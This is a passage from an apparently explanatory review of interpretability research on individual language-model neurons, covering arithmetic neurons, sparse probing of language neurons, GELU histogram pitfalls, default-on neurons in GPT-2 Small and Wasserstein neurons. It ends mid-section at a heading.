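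Baeumel and colleagues assigned a neuron to a digit's group if its score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.4 to 1.0. These thresholds are loose, because a score of F means that the digit pair explains F/(1 + F) of the variance, or 38% for a score of 0.6. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer belonged to at least one group for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues analysed.

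Baeumel and colleagues tested the groups by copying their activations from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might be 123 + 456, whose answer is 579, and the second 123 + 562, whose answer is 685. If the units group controls only the units digit, copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should change the first answer from 579 to 575. The table shows how often the model switched to exactly the predicted answer over 200 pairs of prompts.

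| Model and operator | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are for the threshold that worked best in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic. But a general disruption would rarely change exactly one digit of the answer, so the groups do seem to control separate digits, though much less reliably in the largest model. When the copied units came from a sum that carries, the tens digit usually did not change, so something outside the units group probably handles carrying.

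Baeumel and colleagues looked at the neurons with the highest Fisher scores in Llama 3 8B and found patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues reported. One neuron in the units group responds to even results. Another, in the hundreds group, responds to results from 900 to 999, which are the results whose hundreds digit is 9. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, but describe this check as small and qualitative.

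The suggestion can't cover every pattern. Nikankin and colleagues also matched a subtraction neuron with results divisible by 8, and a multiplication neuron with multiples of 13. Divisibility by 8 or 13 depends on all three digits of the result, so unless these labels are mistaken, such neurons combine information across positions.

### Symbols, words and code

All of these prompts were equations. In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether the neurons keep their roles when the same calculation appears as a word problem or as Python code. The paper ranked neurons separately for each format in three Llama models, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

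For addition and subtraction in the 8B model, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the correct answer's relative logit, even with the rest of the late-layer MLPs mean-ablated. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed it, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The paper also examined calculations that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as an equation. It copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% for multiplication. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90%, while activations from code corrected a more variable share. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The paper concludes that most failures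 occur because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because the model uses different neurons. However, the copied activations come from a successful run, so they may simply supply the answer. The corrections don't show what first went wrong in the failed run.

To compare neurons' roles across formats, the paper repeated the matching procedure in each format and grouped the labels into families, such as "operand range" or "result remainder". The table shows how often a shared neuron had exactly the same families in all three formats.

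| Operator | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, labels shuffled | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 44.3% | 36.0% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 18.5% | 6.0% |

The average for the 8B model is 30.6%, far above chance but well below the 100% expected if every neuron had a fixed role. Exact agreement is a strict test, because a neuron with three families in one format and two of the same three in another counts as a mismatch. The paper therefore also reports Jaccard similarity, the number of families two formats share divided by the number that appear in either, which is 0.67 in this example. Jaccard similarity averages 0.75 between pairs of formats and 0.64 across all three.

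Those averages are high partly because some families are very common. For multiplication, the similarity between pairs is 0.76, but shuffling the labels among neurons gives 0.57. The cutoff lowers the averages, because a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another loses a label although its activations have barely changed. Correlating a neuron's activations across formats, over the same pairs of operands, would avoid both problems. Comparing the share of positive activations in each format would then show whether the neuron also switches sign on the same calculations.

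## Neurons for text and speech features: histograms before and after GELU

No simple test decides whether a token is French, whereas a program can check an Othello position or a sum against a rule. Labels for features like French text usually come from the source of the text, so every token in a French document counts as French. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used labels of this kind to search for single neurons that respond to a feature. Its method, which became a starting point for later work on single neurons, combines a classifier whose only input is one neuron with two histograms of that neuron's activations, one for text with the feature and one for text without it.

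### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose neurons use GELU. They tested more than 100 features, including natural language, programming language, part of speech and facts about people. A probe that reads a whole layer can combine thousands of neurons, so its success doesn't show which neurons represent the feature. The researchers therefore limited each probe to k neurons, with k as low as 1, a method they call sparse probing.

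With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation a. It predicts that the feature is present if

w·a + b > 0

where w and b are fitted to the data. If w is positive, this is the same as a > −b/w. The threshold can fall anywhere, including below zero, and if w is negative the neuron signals the feature by having a low activation. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the neuron is positive when the feature is present.

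Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of ranking neurons, including by mean activation difference. The top neuron by mean difference had an F1 of 0.83, averaged over models and features, using the best layer in each case. A method that searches for the provably best choice did no better and took about 53 seconds rather than 0.3. A random choice scored 0.57. However, all the probes were limited to neurons that already had large differences, at most 1,024 per layer and just 50 for the slowest method. In the largest model, 1,024 is about 6% of a layer. The comparison could easily have missed a weak neuron whose sign matches the feature perfectly.

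The scores also depend on which text without the feature is used for comparison. The data for "social security" contained 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a word pair that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". No single neuron was on only for that phrase, but adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it from nearly everything else.

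### A French neuron and a German neuron

For languages, Gurnee and colleagues used about 28,000 passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, each up to 512 tokens long. The probe received a neuron's average activation over a whole passage, which makes classification much easier than it would be for single tokens. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on 20% of French tokens and on 10% of other tokens, and about 0 on the rest. In a passage of 512 tokens, it is on for about 102 tokens if the passage is French and 51 if it isn't. If the tokens are independent, a threshold of 75 active tokens misclassifies about one French passage in 800 and even fewer of the others, even though the neuron is off for 80% of French tokens.

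Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activation on every token. Their histograms for one French neuron in the 70M model show that it is active almost only on French tokens. They then compared the neuron's average activation on the same token in different languages. This controls for vocabulary, much as comparing only Othello positions with the same latest move would control for that move. A similar check in a larger model showed that a neuron for the programming language Go was active on the word "return" only in Go code.

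Some overlap between the histograms may come from the labels. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, which are labeled non-French because of the document they appear in. Many of the code neurons stay off in comments, which are labeled as code because they are part of a code file. Gurnee and colleagues add that detecting a feature such as "French" may require a model to combine many small clues, and the model may then represent it as a matter of degree. A feature defined by a two-word phrase should have a sharper boundary.

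Ablating the French neuron, by setting its activation to zero on every token, tests whether the model uses it. This raised the loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, by 8% on French passages and hardly changed it on the others. If the loss were 3.0 before ablation, an 8% rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. In the 6.9B model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating a single context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

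Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, used sparse probing to study a German neuron in the same 70M model. They collected 10,000 activation values on German text and 10,000 on English text, trained the one-neuron probe on 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. The best neuron, L3N669, had an F1 of 0.97. With half of the test values from each language, that corresponds to about 60 misses and 60 false alarms, if the two kinds of error are equally common. They report this score but don't plot the two distributions. Since they compared German only with English, the score doesn't measure how the neuron responds to Dutch or Swedish.

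The ablation fixed the German neuron, L3N669, at its average activation on English text, even when the input was German. The loss rose by more than 10% on German text and more than doubled on a set of three-token sequences chosen because they depend strongly on the neuron. Part of the increase on German text was direct, because the neuron raises the logits of common German tokens. The rest came through neurons in later layers that promote the continuations of common German sequences only when L3N669 is active. Their dependence on L3N669 is good evidence that the model itself uses the difference between that neuron's high and low states.

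Researchers can also find context neurons without collecting activations for every feature. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by combining the model's weights with measurements of its attention on one calibration text. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### The same data before and after GELU

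Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on activations but often plotted pre-activations. They probed activations because the model writes weighted sums of activations to the residual stream. They plotted pre-activations because GELU maps all strongly negative inputs to values near zero, which produces an enormous spike in the histogram and hides how those inputs were distributed.

The drawing shows invented data for 100 French tokens and 100 other tokens. Each F stands for five French tokens and each o for five other tokens. Every pre-activation lies in the middle of its bar.

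```
Before GELU
-5 to -4 | ooo
-4 to -3 | oooooo
-3 to -2 | oooooo F
-2 to -1 | ooo F
-1 to  0 | o FFF
 0 to  1 | o FFFFF
 1 to  2 | FFFFFF
 2 to  3 | FFF
 3 to  4 | F

After GELU
-1 to  0 | ooooooooooooooooooo FFFFF
 0 to  1 | o FFFFF
 1 to  2 | FFFFFF
 2 to  3 | FFF
 3 to  4 | F
```

Before GELU, the non-French tokens form a broad hump around −3. After GELU, 95 of them fall in one bar, and narrower bars wouldn't separate them much because 75 of the 95 have activations between −0.02 and 0. The positive half looks the same in both histograms. In each, the neuron is positive on 75% of the French tokens and 5% of the others, so a researcher who defines "on" by sign can use either one.

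A single threshold separates French tokens from non-French tokens better on pre-activations than on activations. On pre-activations, the best threshold is −1, which puts 90 French tokens and 10 non-French tokens on the "on" side and gives an F1 of 0.90. On activations, the best threshold is zero, and the F1 is only 0.83 because 15 French tokens have a pre-activation of −0.5. GELU maps these to −0.154, which is lower than its nearly zero output for tokens at −4.5, so no threshold on activations can group them with the positive French tokens without also including most of the non-French tokens. The F1 score of a probe trained on activations may therefore not match a histogram of pre-activations shown beside it.

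Pre-activation plots can also exaggerate a difference. If every French token had a pre-activation of −2.5 and every other token had −4.5, the two histograms would not overlap. But the neuron would still be off for all tokens, judging by sign, and its outputs for the two groups would differ by less than 0.02. A second axis showing the corresponding activations would make this visible.

Scaling the histograms can also hide false positives from a much larger class. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, and it looked impressive in histograms that showed each class as a distribution. In raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section titles. Suppose a neuron is on for 950 of 1,000 title tokens and for 2,000 of a million others. When both histograms have the same area, the 0.2%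 of other tokens that turn the neuron on are almost invisible, even though they outnumber the title tokens that do so by more than two to one.

### Accurate neurons that the model hardly uses

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their gender, occupation and whether they are alive. To test whether the model relies on these neurons, the researchers prompted it with a few worked examples and had it classify other people. Ablating individual neurons had very little effect on its answers. The researchers suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that several neurons carry the same information and compensate if one is removed.

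The German neurons show that this isn't limited to facts. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, about 2% of the model's neurons, that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Many soon lost that accuracy, and ablating most of the 229 did not noticeably change the loss on German or English text.

Even for L3N669, accuracy was a poor guide to importance. The neuron's F1 reached 0.90 by the 13th training checkpoint and 0.97 by about the 30th. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The neuron could separate the two languages long before the rest of the model came to depend on it, so a histogram from checkpoint 20 would have looked nearly as convincing as one from the finished model.

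Clean histograms thus don't show that anything later in the model uses the neuron's output. For the facts about people, one could help separate the two explanations that Gurnee and colleagues give by ablating all the accurate neurons for one fact together and comparing the effect with that of ablating the same number of random neurons.

### "Activated" as a rank among neurons

Another way to deal with GELU is to rank neurons by the size of their activations instead of choosing a threshold. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied Othello-GPT, did this in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, where they looked for neurons related to speech sounds, pitch and the speaker's gender. They considered the meaning of "activated" clear for sigmoid and ReLU neurons but not for GELU neurons. For each frame, a short slice of audio, they ranked the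 neurons in a layer by the absolute value of their activations and counted the top 1% as activated. In their main model, MelHuBERT, a layer has 3,072 neurons, so about 31 count as activated in each frame.

A neuron counts as related to a speech sound if it is activated in more than 1% of the frames with that sound, the rate expected from a random ranking. To find neurons for male speakers, Lin and colleagues took those related to at least 80% of the sounds spoken by men and removed any that also met this condition for women. They found neurons for female speakers in the same way.

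In a version of the model trained to identify speakers, they then replaced the output vectors of each group with zeros.

| Neurons erased | Increase in error rate, male speakers | Increase in error rate, female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female group | 4.1 | 18.6 |

The definition is therefore good enough to find neurons that matter much more to one group than to the other. It is less suitable for describing when a neuron is on, because taking absolute values removes the sign of the activations and ranking removes their magnitude.

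Absolute values discard the sign. Under GELU this matters only in frames with small activations, because GELU's output never goes below about −0.17. If the 31st-largest absolute activation in a frame is above 0.17, every activated neuron is positive. If it is 0.155, a neuron at −0.16 counts as activated and one at +0.15 does not. Other neurons can have larger negative activations, so losing the sign matters more for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate features. One of its language features is the negative side of neuron 808 in layer 26, whose description mentions French connectors and conjunctions. Taking the absolute value would merge this feature with whatever makes the neuron positive.

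Ranking discards the size of an activation and makes each neuron's state depend on the others. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.3 whenever a certain vowel is present and −0.1 otherwise. Its sign shows exactly when the vowel is present, but if at least 31 neurons in the layer are always above 0.3, the neuron never counts as activated. Conversely, a neuron at 0.05 can count as activated during a pause in speech if most of the layer is closer to zero. Since 1% of the layer is activated in every frame by definition, the method can't detect that a whole layer is more active for some sounds than for others.

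The researchers lose more information when they use the 1% cutoff to form groups. If a neuron activates in 20% of men's frames and 1.5% of women's for every sound, it exceeds the cutoff for both, so they exclude it. A neuron that activates in 1.1% of men's frames and 0.9% of women's stays in the male group, although its rates barely differ.

Some later studies of language neurons again use the sign of the activation to decide whether a neuron is on. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) counts a neuron as active when its activation is above zero and calculates its firing rate in each language. It then scales these rates to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total. For example, firing rates of 60%, 5% and 5% in three languages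 give an entropy of 0.51, compared with 1.10 for equal rates.

Rates of 0.6%, 0.05% and 0.05% also give 0.51, so the score needs a minimum firing rate to exclude neurons that are almost never on. The study of code models required a rate above 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B for at least one language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which uses the same score for natural languages, instead sets the minimum at the 95th percentile, so the required rate depends on how often other neurons fire and can differ between models.

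## GPT-2 neurons that are on by default

A neuron can also mark a condition by switching off. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes seven neurons that are on for most tokens and usually go off when their layer behaves least like a linear function. An eighth neuron, number 2123, does the reverse. All eight are in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 3,072 GELU neurons each. The main results come from 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

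### Sorting tokens by their distance from a linear fit

If every neuron output its pre-activation unchanged, the MLP would be a linear function of its input. Some MLPs are close to linear. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), an earlier preprint, Balogh replaced MLPs in the larger GPT-2 Medium with the best linear fit. In layers 2 to 15, this raised perplexity by only 1.6–2.5%. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model that gives each of n tokens the same probability has a perplexity of n.

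Balogh then looked for the tokens on which the nonlinearity matters. For each token i he recorded the MLP's input xᵢ and output yᵢ. He fitted one matrix W and one vector b to all the tokens and calculated what the fit missed:

δᵢ = yᵢ − (Wxᵢ + b)

The longer the vector δᵢ, the further the MLP departs from linear behaviour on token i. The 25% of tokens with the shortest δᵢ are "near-linear" here, and the 5% with the longest are "strongly nonlinear".

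A neuron counts as on if its GELU output exceeds 0.1, which requires a pre-activation above about 0.18. Negative and weakly positive outputs therefore count as off. The table lists the neurons with the largest shifts between the two groups and how often each was on. The last two columns are calculated from Balogh's counts of how often each neuron was on together with neuron 2123.

| Neuron | Near-linear tokens | Strongly nonlinear tokens | All tokens | Tokens with neuron 2123 on |
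|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | 78% | 32% |
| 2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | 72% | 39% |
| 2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | 79% | 25% |
| 2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | 87% | 33% |
| 1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | 69% | 15% |
| 1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | 79% | 22% |
| 2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | 57% | 40% |
| 2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | 11% | 100% |

Part of this pattern could come from the way Balogh sorted the tokens. A linear fit is most accurate where most of the data lie. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of −2 on 4 tokens, 1 on 48 and 2 on 48. The best straight line through its outputs misses by 0.65 on the 4 tokens where the neuron is off, and by 0.22 and 0.16 on the other two groups. A neuron therefore makes δ longer when it leaves its usual state, whether that state is on or off. The effect is strongest for neurons with large output weights, so the search would tend to pick out such neurons even if they were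 unrelated.

However, the seven default-on neurons tend to switch off together. If they switched independently at the rates in the "all tokens" column, all seven would be off on about 23 of the 500,000 tokens, but Balogh counted 11,358 such tokens.

### How often neurons 2123 and 2 are on together

Neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of all tokens and neuron 2 for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be on for 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.85% of tokens, or about 44,200 tokens. They are on together for 18,259 tokens, which is 59% fewer.

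Balogh also reports an exclusivity score for each pair, which is the share of tokens with exactly one neuron on among those with at least one on. At least one of neurons 2123 and 2 was on for 429,427 tokens, and both were on for 18,259, so their score is 1 − 18,259/429,427 = 95.7%. The other six pairs score between 92.8% and 97.8%, and Balogh calls the relation "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights".

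That claim is too strong, because two independent neurons with the same firing rates would have an exclusivity score of 89%. A neuron that is rarely on can't overlap much with any other. Neuron 2 is also on for about a third of the tokens where neuron 2123 is on. The two neurons do tend to be on for different tokens, but comparing neuron 2's firing rate when neuron 2123 is on and when it is off shows this more clearly than the exclusivity score.

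### What the layer contributes when the seven are off

For each token, Balogh counted how many of the seven default-on neurons were on. He then zeroed the output of the whole layer-11 MLP for tokens with a given count and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

| Default-on neurons that are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Length of MLP output | Perplexity with MLP | Perplexity without MLP | Increase |
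|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

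Removing the MLP worsens the model's predictions about four times as much when none of the seven neurons is on as when all seven are. The states of these neurons therefore indicate how much the layer matters for a token, but neuron 2123, at least, doesn't seem to control this. Setting it alone to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, however many of the seven were on, and forcing it on when all seven were on had no measurable effect.

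Balogh describes the MLP's output as noise when most of the seven default-on neurons are on, and says a model could skip the layer for those tokens because the MLP lowers the correct token's probability on average. When all seven are on, the MLP multiplies that probability by 0.85.

Yet perplexity on the same tokens is 10.1% worse without the MLP. Both results can hold because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, which penalises very low values heavily. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001 without the MLP, and 0.80 and 0.01 with it. The MLP lowers the average probability from 0.45 to 0.41, but it also lowers perplexity from 33 to 11. Since language models learn by minimising the loss, perplexity is the better measure here, and skipping the layer would make the model's predictions worse.

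The tokens that Balogh would skip are also the most numerous. When each group's rise in loss is weighted by its size, tokens with at least five of the seven neurons on contribute about 61% of the MLP's total benefit, compared with about 5% for tokens with none on.

### Other thresholds, random groupings and an untrained network

Balogh repeated the count with five thresholds for "on". The last column gives the difference in neuron 2123's firing rate between tokens with none of the seven neurons on and tokens with all seven on.

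| Threshold | Neuron 2123 on | Default-on neurons on (average) | Average exclusivity | Range of neuron 2123's firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 94.1% | 96.4 points |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 95.9 points |
| 0.10 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 94.3 points |
| 0.50 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 98.5% | 66.3 points |
| 1.00 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 99.3% | 23.0 points |

At every threshold, neuron 2123's firing rate falls steadily as more of the seven default-on neurons are on. The choice of threshold hardly matters between 0.01 and 0.10, since few activations lie in that range, but it matters a great deal above 0.10, because a typical default-on neuron has an activation between 0.1 and 1.0 on about half of all tokens. At a threshold of 1.0, the seven are therefore mostly off, and the name "default-on" no longer fits. Exclusivity is highest at this threshold, even though the pattern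 is weakest there, simply because two neurons that are rarely on are unlikely to be on at the same time.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up from a month later, counts a neuron as on if the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1, so outputs below -0.1 count too. This definition raises the share of tokens for which neuron 2123 is on from 11.3% to 70.9%.

But the change of definition can't account for every difference between the two preprints. The follow-up reports activations above 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, compared with 6.2% in the first preprint. It also describes a large group of activations centred near 0.3. These must be positive, because GELU can't output −0.3, so the first preprint should have counted them as on. Both preprints use the same model and about the same amount of text from the same collection. A histogram of neuron 2123's pre-activations would help settle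 which description is right.

To check whether any similar set of neurons would show the pattern, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups from the layer. Each had seven neurons that were on for more than half of all tokens and one that was on for 1–10%.

- None of the random groups matched the 94.3-point range in the eighth neuron's firing rate. The best reached 53.5 points.
- Ten had a larger ratio between the length of the MLP's output with none of the seven on and its length with all seven on. For the real neurons this ratio is 194.1/70.0, or 2.8.
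- As many as 220 beat the real exclusivity score of 95.8%.

The 220 are unsurprising, because a neuron that is on for 3% of tokens would score 97% against an independent neuron that is on for 78%. Balogh accepts that exclusivity partly reflects firing rates and bases his argument on the range. But he chose the real eight for their large shifts and drew the others at random. The comparison therefore shows that the eight are unusual, but not how surprising it is to find such a set by searching 3,072 neurons.

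In a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights, neuron 2123 was on for about 78% of tokens and the MLP's output had the same length, regardless of how many of the other seven neurons were on. This rules out GELU or the model's architecture as the source of a link between these particular neurons. However, this control has the same weakness, because neuron 2123 of an untrained copy is an arbitrary neuron. A fairer control would repeat the whole search on the untrained copy and compare the best eight neurons found there with the eight from the trained model.

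### What on and off states keep and lose

Balogh also tested how much information is lost when a two-valued state replaces an activation. He used eight neurons, of which only neuron 2600 is also among the seven. One classifier received their on and off states and another received their activations. Both predicted whether a token was among the 25% with the longest δ, which Balogh calls the routing decision. He then used the same two kinds of input to predict the length of the MLP's output.

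| Input | Accuracy on the routing decision | R² for the length of the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|
| On and off states | 79.2% | 0.22 |
| Activations | 78.8% | 0.36 |
| None (constant guess) | 75% | 0 |

The states did slightly better than the activations Balogh computed them from. This is possible because the classifier adds up weighted inputs, so one very large activation can outweigh those of the other seven neurons, while a state can never exceed 1. The states explained only about 60% as much of the variance in the length of the output as the activations did.

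Balogh concludes that the MLP makes a binary decision about each token and that the size of the activations then determines how much the MLP does. The accuracies support this only weakly. Always answering "no" is right 75% of the time, and predictions from the states made only about 17% fewer errors than that, while predictions from the activations made about 15% fewer. When both improve so little on the baseline, they could score almost the same even if one input were much more informative than the other.

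The decision is also binary only because Balogh cut a continuous quantity at its 75th percentile. The harm from removing the MLP falls gradually from 43.3% to 10.1%. If tokens fell into two kinds, one would expect that harm to change sharply at some count, or the lengths of δ to form two separate groups.

### What a search for positive differences misses

Seven of the eight neurons in the first table are on less often when the token is strongly nonlinear. If the rule were "this token is strongly nonlinear", a search that keeps only positive differences, like Maar's 0.17 test on Othello-GPT, would return only neuron 2123.

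F1 has the same bias if only the on state counts as a detection. Strongly nonlinear tokens are 5% of the total, and the firing rates in the first table give these scores:

| Detector of strongly nonlinear tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2123 is on | 36% | 81% | 0.50 |
| Neuron 2 is on | 2% | 26% | 0.03 |
| Neuron 2 is off | 17% | 74% | 0.28 |

Neuron 2 looks useless by the usual score, but its off state is a far better detector, though still a poor one. Ranking neurons by the absolute difference, or scoring both states, avoids this problem with almost no extra work.

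Off states can also be part of a rule involving several neurons. For each token, Balogh wrote the states of his second set of eight neurons as a string of ones and zeros. One string, with neuron 2821 on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common among moderately nonlinear tokens (the 50th to 70th percentile of δ) as among near-linear ones. It occurred mainly on words such as "a", "and", "is" and "the". When neuron 2600 was also on, the typical tokens were "he", "she" and "it", so whether neuron 2600 is off helps distinguish the first group of words from the second.

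Researchers also have to ablate default-on neurons differently. Setting such a neuron to zero roughly imitates its off state, so it tests what the neuron does on ordinary tokens. To test whether the model uses the off state as a signal, a researcher has to hold the neuron at its usual positive value on the tokens where it would otherwise turn off.

### A different account of neuron 2123

Balogh calls neuron 2123 an "exception handler", but Stolfo, Wu and colleagues had already listed it among six "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These neurons have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely in directions with little effect on the logits.

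Entropy neurons act through the normalisation that follows the last layer. An entropy neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. This makes the prediction less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of their combined probability. Shrinking both logits by a fifth reduces this to 83%.

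Five of the six entropy neurons are also among the 20 neurons that Balogh assigns to the exception handler in the follow-up paper. Balogh reports that a core of five neurons, including 2123, supplies 54% of the length of the handler's output, yet removing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh interprets their output as a push toward common words such as "the" and "and", which later contributions overwrite. Stolfo and colleagues list three of these five core neurons as entropy neurons. For at least those three, the entropy-neuron account is a simpler explanation of the same figures, since most of their output barely reaches the logits.

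The original result uses two measures of length, δ and the length of the MLP's output. Neuron 2123 can make both much larger without changing the prediction much. The 2.8-fold increase in output length when the seven default-on neurons are off may therefore overstate how much more the layer is doing. The perplexity figures don't have this problem.

The entropy-neuron account is also incomplete. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, and neuron 2123's average activation changed substantially in the second half. When they stopped its activation from rising above its first-half average, the predictions became slightly less confident, whereas removing an entropy neuron should make them more confident. The small effect is consistent with Balogh's finding that the model hardly changes without this neuron.

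### One author, one small model and unchecked labels

All the evidence that default-on neurons form a system comes from one author's preprints on GPT-2 Small. Balogh ran the analysis on two larger GPT-2 models and found no comparable pattern, but he looked at neurons with the same numbers as those in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium is no more related to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small than any other neuron is. Balogh acknowledges this and leaves a new search in each model to future work. He also raises the possibility that sharp switching results from limited capacity and that wider layers don't need it.

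Even within GPT-2 Small, it is unclear how widespread the pattern is. The first preprint reports weaker versions of it in layer 0 and layers 7 to 10, but the follow-up, which looks for groups of neurons that turn on together, finds nothing comparable outside layer 11.

The descriptions of individual neurons are the least reliable part of this work. Balogh wrote them after looking at the tokens on which each neuron fired most strongly, and he warns that he didn't validate them independently. The descriptions changed within a month. Neuron 2 went from "general punctuation" to "clausal continuation", and neuron 2460 from "content words" to "relational embedding", with "an", "into" and "per" as examples. The first preprint describes the tokens on which all seven neurons are off as function words like "a" and "the". The follow-up describes them as paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and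 reports that all seven are on for function words. The change in the definition of "on" may explain some of these differences, but a published label for one of these neurons is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require independently labelled tokens, for example from a standard part-of-speech tagger, and the neuron's firing rates on tokens that fit the label and tokens that don't.

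## Studies in which negative values still carry information

In Balogh's experiment on GPT-2, on and off states predicted one decision about as well as the activations did. But an on/off label treats all negative outputs alike. A GELU neuron that outputs −0.17 on one token and −0.001 on another is off both times, and if later layers respond to the difference, the label leaves out part of what the neuron does. Two recent studies suggest that this is a practical problem. One removed the negative values from a small set of neurons and measured the damage. The other found that most pre-activations in a trained model lie in the range where a higher pre-activation gives a lower GELU output.

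### Wasserstein neurons

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose pre-activations are far from normally distributed. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute its simplest version, one draws equally many values from each distribution, sorts both lists, pairs the values in order and averages the gaps.

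Kong and colleagues recorded each neuron's pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and measured the distance of the resulting distribution from a standard normal. A neuron with normally distributed pre-activations has a distance of zero, whatever their mean. If a neuron's pre-activation is −3 on half the tokens and 1 on the other half, rescaling turns these values into −1 and 1, and the distance is about 0.54.

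Rescaling discards the position of zero, so a high score doesn't show whether a distribution departs from normal on the negative or the positive side. Kong and colleagues therefore also looked at the histograms. In models with GELU or SiLU, the departures were mostly on the negative side. This was less pronounced in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU.

They chose these neurons because of a second property, which they call mapping difficulty. It measures how far apart a neuron's pre-activations are for inputs that are close together. For random pairs of tokens, they divided the distance between the two input vectors by the largest such distance, and the distance between the two pre-activations by the median such distance. Mapping difficulty is the second result divided by the first, averaged over all the pairs. For example, a pair whose inputs are 0.25 of the largest distance apart and whose pre-activations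 are twice the median distance apart contributes 2 / 0.25 = 8 to the average.

Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty pick out mostly the same neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the top 1% by each measure is 143 neurons. The two sets shared between 115 and 130 neurons, depending on the layer. The overlap with the most skewed neurons was smaller, at most 99, which suggests that Wasserstein distance measures more than skew.

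### Two tokens, both negative

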